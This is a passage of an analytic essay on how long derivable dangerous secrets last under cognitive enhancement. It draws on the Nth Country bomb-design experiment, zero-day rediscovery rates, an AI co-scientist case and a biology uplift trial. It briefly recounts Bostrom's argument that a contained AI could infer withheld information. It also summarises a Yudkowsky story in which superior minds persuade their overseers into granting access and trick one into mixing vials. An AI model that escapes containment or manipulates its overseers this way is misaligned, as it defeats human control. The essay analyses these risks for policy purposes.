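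The examples show that sorting facts one at a time into safe and dangerous is not enough to keep a derivable fact hidden, even when the sorters are experts who control all the documents. But they concern salaries, census records and a circulation problem, so they don't show that any catastrophic fact is derivable.

### How long a derivable secret might last

A simple model shows how enhancement could change how long a derivable fact stays secret. Suppose *n* people are looking for the withheld fact, and each would find it at a small, constant rate of *r* per year. The chance that one searcher fails for *T* years is exp(−*rT*). If they search independently, the chance that all of them fail is exp(−*nrT*), so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − exp(−*nrT*). The average wait for the first success is 1/(*nr*) years.

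Suppose ten searchers each succeed at a rate of one in a thousand per year, and enhancement multiplies that rate by either nine (the speed-up in the example of Luuk's model of insight) or fifty.

| | Average wait | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Without enhancement | 100 years | 4.9% |
| Rate multiplied by 9 | 11 years | 36% |
| Rate multiplied by 50 | 2 years | 92% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *r* for a dangerous secret. The nearest evidence is how long real secrets have lasted (see "Cases in which withheld knowledge was found again"). The model is useful mainly for showing that only the product *nr* matters. Making ten searchers fifty times better has the same effect as adding 490 searchers of the original ability.

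Arbitrary facts, such as AES keys, are different. The machine guessing a key has about a one in 10^13 chance of finding it each year. If the machine became fifty times faster, its owner would still expect to wait about a hundred billion years.

Real searchers are not independent, however. They read the same journals and often share the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the whole field holds a false belief that makes success impossible. The 92 per cent chance of success then falls to 46 per cent, and no number of extra searchers could raise it above 50. Enhancement might help someone notice the false belief, in which case the model underestimates its effect. But if everyone received the same enhancement, they might all reason better and still share the same mistakes.

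The rate is unlikely to be constant either, because general science keeps advancing, as it does in Bostrom's story of easy nukes. If the unenhanced rate grew by 5 per cent a year, the chance of rederivation within fifty years would be about 89 per cent instead of 39. Many secrets that look safe for a century would not be, even without enhancement. The need for experiments, however, slows rederivation. If a searcher can't avoid three years of laboratory work, only two of the first five years are left for the search that enhancement speeds up, and the chance of rederivation within five years falls from 92 per cent to 63.

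The people keeping a secret may also increase the number of searchers. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. If a clumsy ban attracts ninety new searchers, the average wait drops from 100 years to 10. He notes that merely showing that something is possible also helps searchers, because they can try to replicate it with more confidence that there is something to find.

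The model also assumes that the searchers don't share what they learn. In practice scientists publish partial results, which raises everyone's rate. Whether finders keep the finished secret to themselves also matters a great deal, because the model gives the wait until somebody finds the fact, not until somebody does harm with it. Suppose only one finder in a hundred would misuse the secret, and the other 99 would tell nobody. If enhancement multiplies the rate by fifty, the average wait is then 200 years for a dangerous finder, compared with two years for any finder. If one finder in ten would misuse the secret or publish it, the wait is 20 years.

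## Cases in which withheld knowledge was found again

Applying the waiting-time model to a real secret requires knowing how quickly people work out withheld facts. The most direct test is to ask capable people to reconstruct a secret they do not know. An American weapons laboratory did this in the 1960s with the design of an atomic bomb.

### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about how many other countries might follow, which they called the Nth country problem. In May 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, began testing whether a few well-trained people could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no classified information. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reproduces the rules, which called for a yield large enough to matter militarily.

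The laboratory gave the job to physicists who had just finished their PhDs. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began half-time in 1964, and Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965. They had written their theses on beta decay, iron under high pressure and liquid helium. Dobson knew in outline how a bomb worked but had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden had taken a one-semester course that touched on fission. The summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) describes them as having "no nuclear knowledge", which is an exaggeration.

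The physicists could read anything in the open literature and ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and experiments based on published methods. All requests and answers had to be in writing, because a raised eyebrow from a weapons designer could have been a hint. The staff answered only what the physicists asked. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) compares the staff to a New Englander who agrees with a tourist that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

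The isolation wasn't perfect, since the three worked inside a weapons laboratory. They kept a list of possible leaks, which included a colleague's remark about thermonuclear weapons and a suggestive paperweight. But the arrangement also slowed them down, because they spent a lot of time wording their requests and, unlike a real national team, couldn't explain and defend their ideas to a larger group of colleagues.

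The physicists submitted a final design in December 1966, after about three man-years of work. Almost half of that time went on reports and other documentation, according to Dobson and his co-authors, although the physicists felt that writing had improved their understanding. They had chosen the harder of the two basic types of bomb, partly because they found the problem more appealing. They considered their design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one.

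The three had an advantage over the much larger and more experienced wartime team at Los Alamos because they knew that a bomb could be built. They also had two decades of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors.

Under the rules, the physicists also had to assume that any material could be made into any shape, and the laboratory left out the problem of producing the nuclear material. The experiment is therefore evidence for premise 2, that some catastrophic knowledge can be derived, but not for premise 3, that having the knowledge is nearly enough to act on it.

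### Whether the design would have worked

The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), doubts that the experiment proved as much as people claim. He points out that government censors blacked out every passage of the summary report that could show whether the design would have worked. In the surviving parts of an in-house critique, two Livermore physicists, Eby and Germain, reported that their own calculations disagreed with two of the team's figures, though they used computer codes the team did not have. They also wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed "unwarranted".

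The main evidence that the bomb would have worked is something Dobson told a journalist decades later. He recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the reports, took him and Selden aside after a presentation and told them that their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein gives this little weight because the phrase is so vague. He guesses that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, if it had exploded at all.

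These verdicts are closer than they sound. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), and a yield of three or four kilotons could loosely be called the same order of magnitude. Frank could have been right that the bomb would explode even if Eby and Germain were right that nobody could be confident of its yield.

Documents released since Wellerstein wrote slightly strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. The National Security Archive (2025) published the 1969 report, in which Frank says that the experiment's success was not itself classified, and a State Department notice in which an official called the design "workable". But Frank had helped run the experiment, and the official had learned of the result from a briefing. The laboratory evidently believed that the design would work in some sense, though outsiders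 still can't check the calculations.

The experiment also bears on premise 4, that better general cognition makes rederivation easier. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. He said that the laboratory selected strictly for the ability to do independent research, and that these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. If exactly that quartile could succeed, which Frank didn't claim, then enhancement that raised the other three quartiles to the same level would quadruple the number of American physics PhDs who could design a bomb.

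Wellerstein puts more emphasis on experience. He doubts that three postdocs had the mix of skills needed for a design they could trust, and thinks a trio of more advanced physicists with some knowledge of engineering and chemistry might have done better. General cognition would help people acquire that experience faster but would not replace it. The laboratory could have learned more about this by also giving the task to a weaker or more experienced team, but it tested only one team.

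If the design counts as a success, the team needed about three person-years to find it. The earlier illustration of the waiting-time model gave each searcher a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per year, so these physicists were roughly three hundred times faster. One success is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and the laboratory had told them exactly what to look for. Still, the result suggests that a secret can last for decades mainly because few able people work full time on finding it.

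### Multiple discovery

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. They concluded that inventions don't depend on any single inventor and are inevitable once the preconditions exist, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*.

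The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961 and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once need a special explanation. His examples included Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who left many discoveries unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that others later made those discoveries independently. Cavendish is a useful case here because his results were unavailable, although he wasn't withholding them to protect anyone.

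Merton also argued that scientists' anxiety about priority is evidence for his view. In the historian Brooke's summary, scientists hurry because they expect someone else to make the same discovery, which means that many discoveries look unique only because one scientist finished before the others. Lemley makes a similar claim about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He writes that surveys of hundreds of significant inventions show that two or more teams independently produced almost all of them at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often came from accidents.

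Withholding a discovery would achieve little if others were certain to make it, but Merton was careful about the word "inevitable". Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, notes that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. Nobody can therefore say how many scientists, and of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If only one or two people are working on a problem, they may well not solve it.

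Merton comes close to stating premise 4 in his account of genius. He argues that less talented scientists would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. The waiting-time model is based on the same assumption, that better searchers and more searchers are interchangeable.

### How often scientists duplicate a discovery

Lists of famous cases can't show how common duplication is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that try to count it across whole fields, and the rates are surprisingly low.

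| Evidence | Share discovered independently |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academics in 1966 | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% of proteins |
| US patent disputes over who invented first | About 0.02% of patents |

The first figure is inferred from the survey, in which 1.2 per cent of the academics said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the chance for a whole project is about twice that. The patent figure is probably too low as a measure of how often people have the same idea, because it counts only formal disputes that reached a decision.

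Clancy uses these numbers to ask what would happen if a scientist abandoned an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will publish it within twenty years. So a randomly chosen secret would have a fairly good chance of lasting two decades, even if nobody tried to stop others from finding it.

However, important ideas attract more searchers. Among protein structures, the group that drew the most interest received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the chance of discovery were 10 per cent a year instead, the chance that nobody succeeds in twenty years would fall to 12 per cent. Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to stay undiscovered are those whose importance nobody can see in advance.

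War has also separated scientific communities for long enough to show what each would find alone. During the First World War, citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and scientists on the two sides increasingly studied different topics. American and Soviet mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. When contact improved, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

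This is evidence against the idea that capable people quickly rediscover whatever someone keeps from them. But the Americans weren't trying to reconstruct Soviet mathematics, and most were working on other problems. A government's rivals, by contrast, may try to reproduce a weapon they know it has.

Even the low rates would offer little protection if enhancement multiplied them. A chance of 2.5 per cent a year gives about a 40 per cent chance of rediscovery within twenty years. If enhancement made the searchers nine times faster, as in the earlier example of insight, that would rise to about 99 per cent. The studies don't show whether such a speed-up is possible, because they count how often people duplicate each other's work and don't measure how able those people are.

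### Public-key cryptography

A government once kept a major discovery in cryptography secret, and outsiders made it again within a few years. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, by courier or in person. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps a different key that unscrambles it.

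James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle, but he couldn't find a practical method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician, joined the agency, heard about the problem and, by his own later account, solved it in about half an hour. His colleague Malcolm Williamson found a related method for agreeing on a key the following year. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997.

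Meanwhile, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented nearly the same system that Cocks had found. The method had therefore stayed secret for about four years. The outsiders had no leaked documents and, unlike the physicists at Livermore, they didn't know anyone had succeeded.

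The speed of Cocks's solution fits premise 4, but it is hard to say why he was so fast. He was clearly very able, but he had also studied number theory, which the solution needed, and he hadn't spent years on approaches that didn't work. An idea that had frustrated other people for three years was all the guidance he needed, as with Bostrom's conjuror and the twin. Someone with greater general cognition but no number theory might have taken much longer.

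Cocks's discovery was also mathematical. He needed no laboratory, and anyone could check with pencil and paper that his method worked. Secrets of this kind should be among the quickest to rediscover, so four years is a poor guide to how long a secret in chemistry would last.

### Software flaws

Rediscovery is easier to measure in software, because many people search the same programs for flaws and keep dated records of what they find. Governments keep some flaws secret to use for spying, which gives them a practical reason to ask how soon someone else will find the same ones. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day.

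Two studies published in 2017 gave very different estimates of how often software flaws are rediscovered. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied about 200 zero-day exploits from a private source. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. For *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, such as web browsers and the Android operating system. They estimated that 15 to 20 per cent had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

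If these yearly rates stayed constant, outsiders would find about a quarter of the flaws within five years by the RAND estimate, and 56 to 67 per cent by the other.

Much of the gap probably comes from which flaws each group studied. The exploits in the RAND study belonged to skilled specialists who wanted flaws that would stay secret, so they had reason to prefer obscure ones. Herr and his colleagues took their flaws from the records of software makers, many of which pay people who report problems. Many people were already looking where those flaws were found, so different people were more likely to find the same one.

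The groups also counted differently. RAND could detect a rediscovery only when someone made the flaw public, so it would have missed a foreign intelligence agency that found the same flaw and said nothing. Herr and his colleagues could count duplicate reports that never became public, but people generally stop reporting a flaw once the maker has repaired it, so they would have missed later rediscoveries. Both figures may therefore underestimate how often a second person could have found a flaw.

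Neither study measured the searchers' ability, so they support premise 2 better than premise 4. They show that people rediscover particular hidden facts at a measurable rate, and that the rate depends heavily on where the facts are and who is looking. The figures are from 2017. If thousands of people now run similar AI tools on the same programs, they should find many of the same flaws, so the current rate of duplication is probably higher.

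### An AI system and an unpublished result

AI systems offer another way to test whether a better reasoner can work out unreleased knowledge. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, which proposes and ranks research hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it why certain pieces of DNA turn up in many different species of bacteria. His group had already found the answer but had not published it.

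Penadés and his colleagues had spent about a decade on the problem. They concluded that the pieces of DNA use parts taken from various viruses to reach new species. Two days after Penadés described the question to the system, it produced a list of hypotheses with this one at the top.

*New Scientist* later reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the group, which showed that the pieces of DNA take parts from viruses. The remaining step was therefore much smaller than the first reports suggested. Penadés agreed that the necessary information had already been published, but said that it was in different places and that the system had put it together.

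The objection weakens the claim that the system made a great discovery, but premise 2 requires only that a withheld result follow from published ones, as it did in Swanson's work on fish oil and apparently did here. The objection also undermines the comparison between two days and ten years, because much of the decade went into producing the published clues and running the experiments that confirmed the answer, and the system did neither.

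The case also gives little evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Penadés chose a well-defined question that he knew had an answer, and a single match can't show how many similar questions the system would have got wrong. A censor would want to know how often such a system can tell unpublished results from plausible errors when tested on a hundred of each.

### Secrets that nobody found again

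Apart from the RAND study and the attempts to measure duplication across whole fields, most of this evidence has the same bias. Historians can write about withheld knowledge only if someone finds it again or the original holders reveal it. A list of 150 rediscoveries could come from a world in which people hid 150 discoveries and all of them were found again, or from one in which people hid 15,000 and 99 per cent stayed hidden.

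The record can also undercount rediscoveries. Between 1977 and 1997, people outside the intelligence agencies had no reason to count public-key cryptography as a rediscovery, because GCHQ's earlier work was still secret. Other secrets may have been found several times by people who each decided to say nothing. This is quite likely for dangerous knowledge, since both responsible scientists and would-be attackers have reasons to stay silent.

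Some potential rediscoveries also go unseen because, once a result is public, the people most able to find it independently usually read about it and turn to something else. According to Clancy, later patent applications that conflicted with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent after the American patent office began publishing applications at 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Some inventors had apparently been repeating others' work only because they couldn't see it.

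A fairer test would begin with a complete set of secrets and follow each one, whether or not it was found again. RAND came close to this by starting with a private stockpile. Clancy suggests a similar test for mathematics, taking the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and checking how many had an American counterpart. Historians could try the same with declassified government files, but they would have to choose the files carefully, because officials are more willing to release a secret once outsiders have discovered it. Even a complete archive of released documents would therefore contain too high a share of rediscovered secrets.

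## Experiments, materials and practical skill as limits on reasoning

The Livermore physicists designed a bomb on paper, but building it would also have required producing plutonium and machining the parts. Premise 3 of the argument, that having the knowledge is enough, or nearly enough, to act on it, therefore looks false for nuclear weapons. Premise 4 has a similar weakness. Better general cognition makes rederivation easier only where thinking is the slow part, and it doesn't shorten a chemist's wait for a reaction to finish.

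How reassuring these limits are depends on how far a very able mind could get without experiments, materials or practice. Some writers think it could get very far.

### The case that reasoning needs little evidence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether people could keep a far more capable AI safe by "stunting" it, which means limiting its intellect or its access to information. As Luuk summarizes the chapter, Bostrom thinks withholding information is unreliable because the AI could infer a great deal from little evidence, or even from reasoning alone. Limiting its intellect would make it less useful. Someone who wants to enhance doctors' reasoning while keeping dangerous facts from them has much the same problem, because the reasoning ability that makes the enhancement valuable would also help the doctors infer those facts.

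The boldest version of this view comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) short story *That Alien Message*, which imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as they are now. One day the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. The flickering stops after about six weeks, when some four million bits have arrived, and the next batch comes ten years later. Physicists infer that each batch is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. They work out how the objects move and predict the fifth picture almost exactly.

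Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that an ideally rational superintelligence watching through a webcam would invent general relativity "as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there are limits, since one bit of evidence can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities (weighted by their probability) and gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he thinks these limits are far above anything humans have achieved, so they offer little reassurance.

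The story is fiction, and Yudkowsky hasn't claimed experimental support for the webcam example. When someone offered a machine that had rediscovered physical laws from data as evidence for his view, he appears to have replied, in *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, that it was "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo", because the researchers had told the machine to look for conservation laws and had chosen a situation where that advice would be useful.

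Even in the story, reasoning isn't enough by itself. The humans learn enough about the aliens' psychology to talk them into granting internet access, but they then learn a great deal from the experiments in the aliens' physics papers. Later they persuade an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of some vials that arrive in the post.

### What a falling apple leaves open

A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), arguing mainly that the video fits too many theories. Every mass might attract every other, as Newton thought, or mass might curve spacetime, as Einstein thought. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. A webcam could not detect any difference in how the apple fell in these four cases.

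Probability theory makes the difficulty exact. For two theories A and B,

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true).

If both theories predict the same video, the fraction in brackets equals one and the odds don't change, even with a thousand more frames. The viewer can still prefer the simpler theory, but that preference comes from the odds before the evidence.

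Telling the theories apart requires a different kind of observation. Two small apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple roughly ten billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls, but this took a deliberate experiment with a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

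Part of the dispute is about wording. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be on the superintelligence's list of hypotheses, but titotal mostly attacks the stronger claim that the superintelligence would have good reason to believe it. A commenter on titotal's essay argued that a mind used to thinking in curved geometry might find Einstein's theory about as simple as Newton's. titotal replied that this was defensible for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, but not for someone who had seen three pictures.

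Turning a hypothesis about a dangerous secret into knowledge takes time and money. Suppose reasoning alone narrows a problem to 20 equally likely designs. Finding the right one takes about ten checks on average, so the search lasts about ten hours if each check takes an hour, but about five years if each takes six months.

The essay also concedes that no real AI would be as short of evidence as the imaginary one. An enhanced scientist wouldn't be either, since they could read every published measurement. Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome without doing any experiments, because other people had already done the ones he needed. Missing evidence therefore protects a secret only until someone publishes the observation needed to work it out.

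### Slow tests

Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer, where testing an idea is slow. He cites an estimate of about 10^33 possible drug-like molecules. A chemist may need weeks to make one of them, toxicity tests can take months, and clinical trials take years. He also asks why Archimedes, presumably as gifted as Einstein, didn't discover relativity. Archimedes lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the measurements of light that prompted the theory, and Luuk argues that no amount of intelligence could have replaced them.

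In Luuk's model of insight, which illustrated premise 4 earlier, *β* measures a researcher's intelligence as the chance of picking a good hypothesis through insight instead of at random, and *r* is the share of good ones in the pool. If *β*₁ is the intelligence of the more able researcher and *β*₀ that of the less able one, the more able one reaches the next good hypothesis faster by a factor of

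*M* = [*β*₁ + (1 − *β*₁)*r*] / [*β*₀ + (1 − *β*₀)*r*].

With *β*₁ = 0.9, *β*₀ = 0.1 and *r* = 0.1, this is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8. The able researcher needs 1.1 tests on average and the less able one needs 5.3. If a test takes a day, both can expect an answer within a week. If it takes a year, the able researcher still waits more than a year on average, and a project that needs ten successes in sequence takes her about eleven years, compared with ten for a perfect researcher.

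Luuk explored this with a computer simulation in which an agent searched through 100 real hypotheses and 900 dead ends. The agent could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Each test took one unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical version. Luuk also ran both versions with authorization delays, in which ten of the hypotheses that unlocked the most others took much longer to test, as if somebody had to approve each one. The table shows the average time each agent needed to finish.

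| | Digital | Digital, with delays | Physical | Physical, with delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 0.1 | 90.3 | 146 | 8,753 | 10,093 |
| *β* = 0.9 | 10.5 | 51.5 | 979 | 1,846 |
| *β* = 1 (perfect choice) | 9.4 | 50.3 | 902 | 1,732 |
| Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 8.9 | 5.5 |

Even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were fast. Most of that difference comes from the longer tests, although Luuk also made the physical problem more complicated. The agent with *β* = 0.1 and fast tests finished in a tenth of the time the perfect agent took with slow tests.

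In the digital version, delays cut the advantage of the more intelligent agent from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that delays are especially effective against intelligent agents, which waste so little time that a fixed wait makes up most of their total. This is true proportionally, since the delays made the agent with *β* = 0.9 about five times slower and the agent with *β* = 0.1 only 1.6 times slower. But the less intelligent agent lost more total time, and the more intelligent agent with delays still finished before the less intelligent agent without them. Every authorization in the simulation was also eventually granted, whereas a real official can refuse.

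Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration of his assumptions. It models AI agents, not people, and is not an empirical test. The limit on the speed-up follows from the assumption that intelligence only chooses the next test. A good scientist may also design one experiment that eliminates many theories at once, as the comparison of the Moon and the apple did, or build an instrument that makes later tests faster. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could shorten tests, but he keeps the length of a test fixed.

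The simulation also leaves out knowledge that people gain by reasoning alone, so it can't settle the dispute over the webcam. Luuk replies to Bostrom that even brilliant predictions become knowledge only when someone confirms them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Confirmation is the right standard for science, but someone who wants to do harm can gamble on an unconfirmed design. The physicists at Livermore considered their design credible without a test. Still, an attacker whose design fails may be caught before trying again.

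### Materials and permission

Luuk sums up his view of intelligence, knowledge and control in a formula for what an agent can achieve:

competence = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*,

where *I* is intelligence, *K* is relevant knowledge and *C* is control (the actions open to the agent), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term represents new discoveries that the agent can use. The second represents following a known recipe, which takes little intelligence, and the third represents power that needs neither, such as that of a foolish dictator.

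Suppose someone has *I* = 0.2, *K* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.1. Their competence is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.16. Raising *I* to 0.9 increases it to only 0.195, while raising *C* to 0.5 instead increases it to 0.8. Luuk intends the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law, so only the pattern in these numbers matters.

Building a nuclear weapon takes more than expertise. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list of what a country would need: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, a test site, institutions able to manage a large construction project, and scientists and specialists. Enhancement would improve the scientists and specialists but wouldn't supply the uranium. According to the National Security Archive, an appendix to the Livermore report named plutonium production as the main expense of such a weapon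 and estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million and need several hundred people to run them.

The formula treats intelligence and control as separate, but in a human life they are connected. An able person tends to earn more and get better jobs, and may end up running the laboratory that was supposed to deny her access. She may also talk people into helping, like the humans in Yudkowsky's story. Luuk replies that persuasion works badly where no single person can grant access, because she would have to persuade several people through separate channels. That is a good argument for requiring several people's approval, but many laboratories and suppliers don't require it.

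### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, a beginner who follows a baker's recipe may still not know when the dough feels right.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge has been crucial to nuclear weapons. Their evidence is the history of how the weapons spread and the recollections of designers. They argue that if all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented. Anyone who wanted them back would partly have to reinvent them rather than simply copy the old ones.

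Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the pair's definition of the opposite, explicit knowledge, as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". A spy can pass on explicit knowledge in documents. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed diagram of the atomic bomb and his attempt at a full description (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. We can't tell from the delay how much skill the description left out, because Soviet engineers also had to produce plutonium in that time.

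The Manhattan Project is better evidence that clever people underestimate practical work. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had not expected to be difficult.

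But someone first acquired this tacit knowledge through practice, so others can too. Having to acquire it slows people down, and the important questions are by how much and whether enhancement would shorten the delay.

### A trial with laboratory novices

The best direct evidence comes from a randomized trial in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off.

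The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance.

The trial could not rule out that AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was higher among AI users.

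The low success rate in both groups matters more for premise 3. The participants could read anything on the open web about these procedures, and the researchers gave them the materials and an equipped laboratory, but only nine of the 153 completed the sequence. Outside the study, they would also have had to find the materials, set up the laboratory and combine the separate tasks into one project. However, each participant had at most 156 hours, and a determined person could practise for years.

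One result points the other way. Biologists regard growing cells without contaminating them as a skill learned from a mentor, and the researchers expected novices to struggle. Yet 55 per cent of those with only the internet succeeded, as did 69 per cent of those with AI. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like, which is hard to describe in words.

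The trial tested access to AI, which isn't cognitive enhancement. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and a person who borrows an answer may miss errors that someone with better general cognition might notice. Hong and colleagues measured the participants' nonverbal reasoning, and in the internet-only group people with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells, with an odds ratio of 1.95. The ratio among the AI users was similar, at 1.84, but didn't reach statistical significance. This was an exploratory result on one task, and better reasoners may differ in other ways, such as patience. It is still the nearest thing in the trial to evidence about enhancement, and it suggests that general cognition helps people with practical work as well as with theory.

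### How the limits could weaken

Tacit knowledge often becomes explicit, and Shariati (2008) points out in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"* that there is no permanent line between the two. The Physics Today article had discussed a practical trick for assembling centrifuges as an example of tacit knowledge, and printing the trick made it explicit. Shariati adds that people produce knowledge as well as pass it on, so a country cut off from foreign laboratories may discover the trick independently. Neither point shows that people can write down every skill, but an enhanced expert might be better than today's experts at noticing what her hands are doing and explaining it to others.

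Enhanced people would probably also learn skills faster, as the reasoning scores in the trial suggest. This presumably has a limit, because some of the time is spent waiting. The AI users who succeeded in growing cells did so about six days earlier than the others, but a better understanding of the cells could not make them divide faster.

Running many experiments at once also helps less than one might expect. A hundred teams can each test a different design in the same year, but any experiment that depends on their results has to wait until the year ends. Luuk makes this point about automated laboratories, which could run more experiments without shortening the longest ones.

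Luuk accepts that most of these limits don't apply to purely digital work. Tests in software may take seconds, and the AI model that found HAWK's weakness needed less than three days.

### Which kinds of harm this leaves

For digital attacks, premise 3 is close to true. An enhanced programmer who worked out how to break into a system could often test the method on her own computer and then use it. The remaining protection comes mainly from the target. If opening a dam requires two people to turn physical keys, a flaw in the software isn't enough to open it. Luuk recommends building more systems this way, which he calls putting "physics in the loop". Many valuable systems, including much of banking, still have no such barrier.

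Premise 3 is false for nuclear weapons, at least for individuals and small groups. Their main obstacle is getting uranium or plutonium, not withheld knowledge, so enhancing everyone's reasoning would change little as long as those materials stayed under guard. A government that already has reactors, however, may lack only the design and the skill.

Biology and chemistry are harder to judge. Ordinary laboratories hold many of the necessary materials, so the protection comes largely from slow experiments and the need for practical skill. The trial suggests that this protects considerably against beginners, but the doctor who wants to understand a disease may already have a laboratory and years of practice. Enhancement could then supply the one thing she lacks. Premise 3 is therefore closest to true for trained people, who are also among those with the best reasons to ask for enhancement.

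The least certain case is technology that nobody has discovered. Guarding uranium works because every known design for a nuclear weapon needs it or plutonium. In Bostrom's story of easy nukes, a piece of metal and some glass are enough, and premise 3 is true by stipulation. Nobody knows whether anything like that exists, but an enhanced researcher could look both for designs that governments keep secret and for new ones that avoid the guarded materials. A new design would still need tests, and slow tests would give other people some time to notice.

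## What information controls still achieve

How long a secret can last matters more when officials have no scarce material, such as uranium, to guard. Better reasoning weakens some secrets much more than others.

| What the control protects | Example | Effect of better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary fact | A launch code | Almost none |
| A derivable fact | A weapon design | The secret fails sooner |
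| A lack of attention | A dangerous link between two published findings | Little, until people search systematically |

An enhanced person cannot work out a launch code by reasoning, but might still steal it or persuade someone to reveal it, so the code still has to be guarded. When a fact can be derived, secrecy only delays its discovery, and enhancement shortens that delay.

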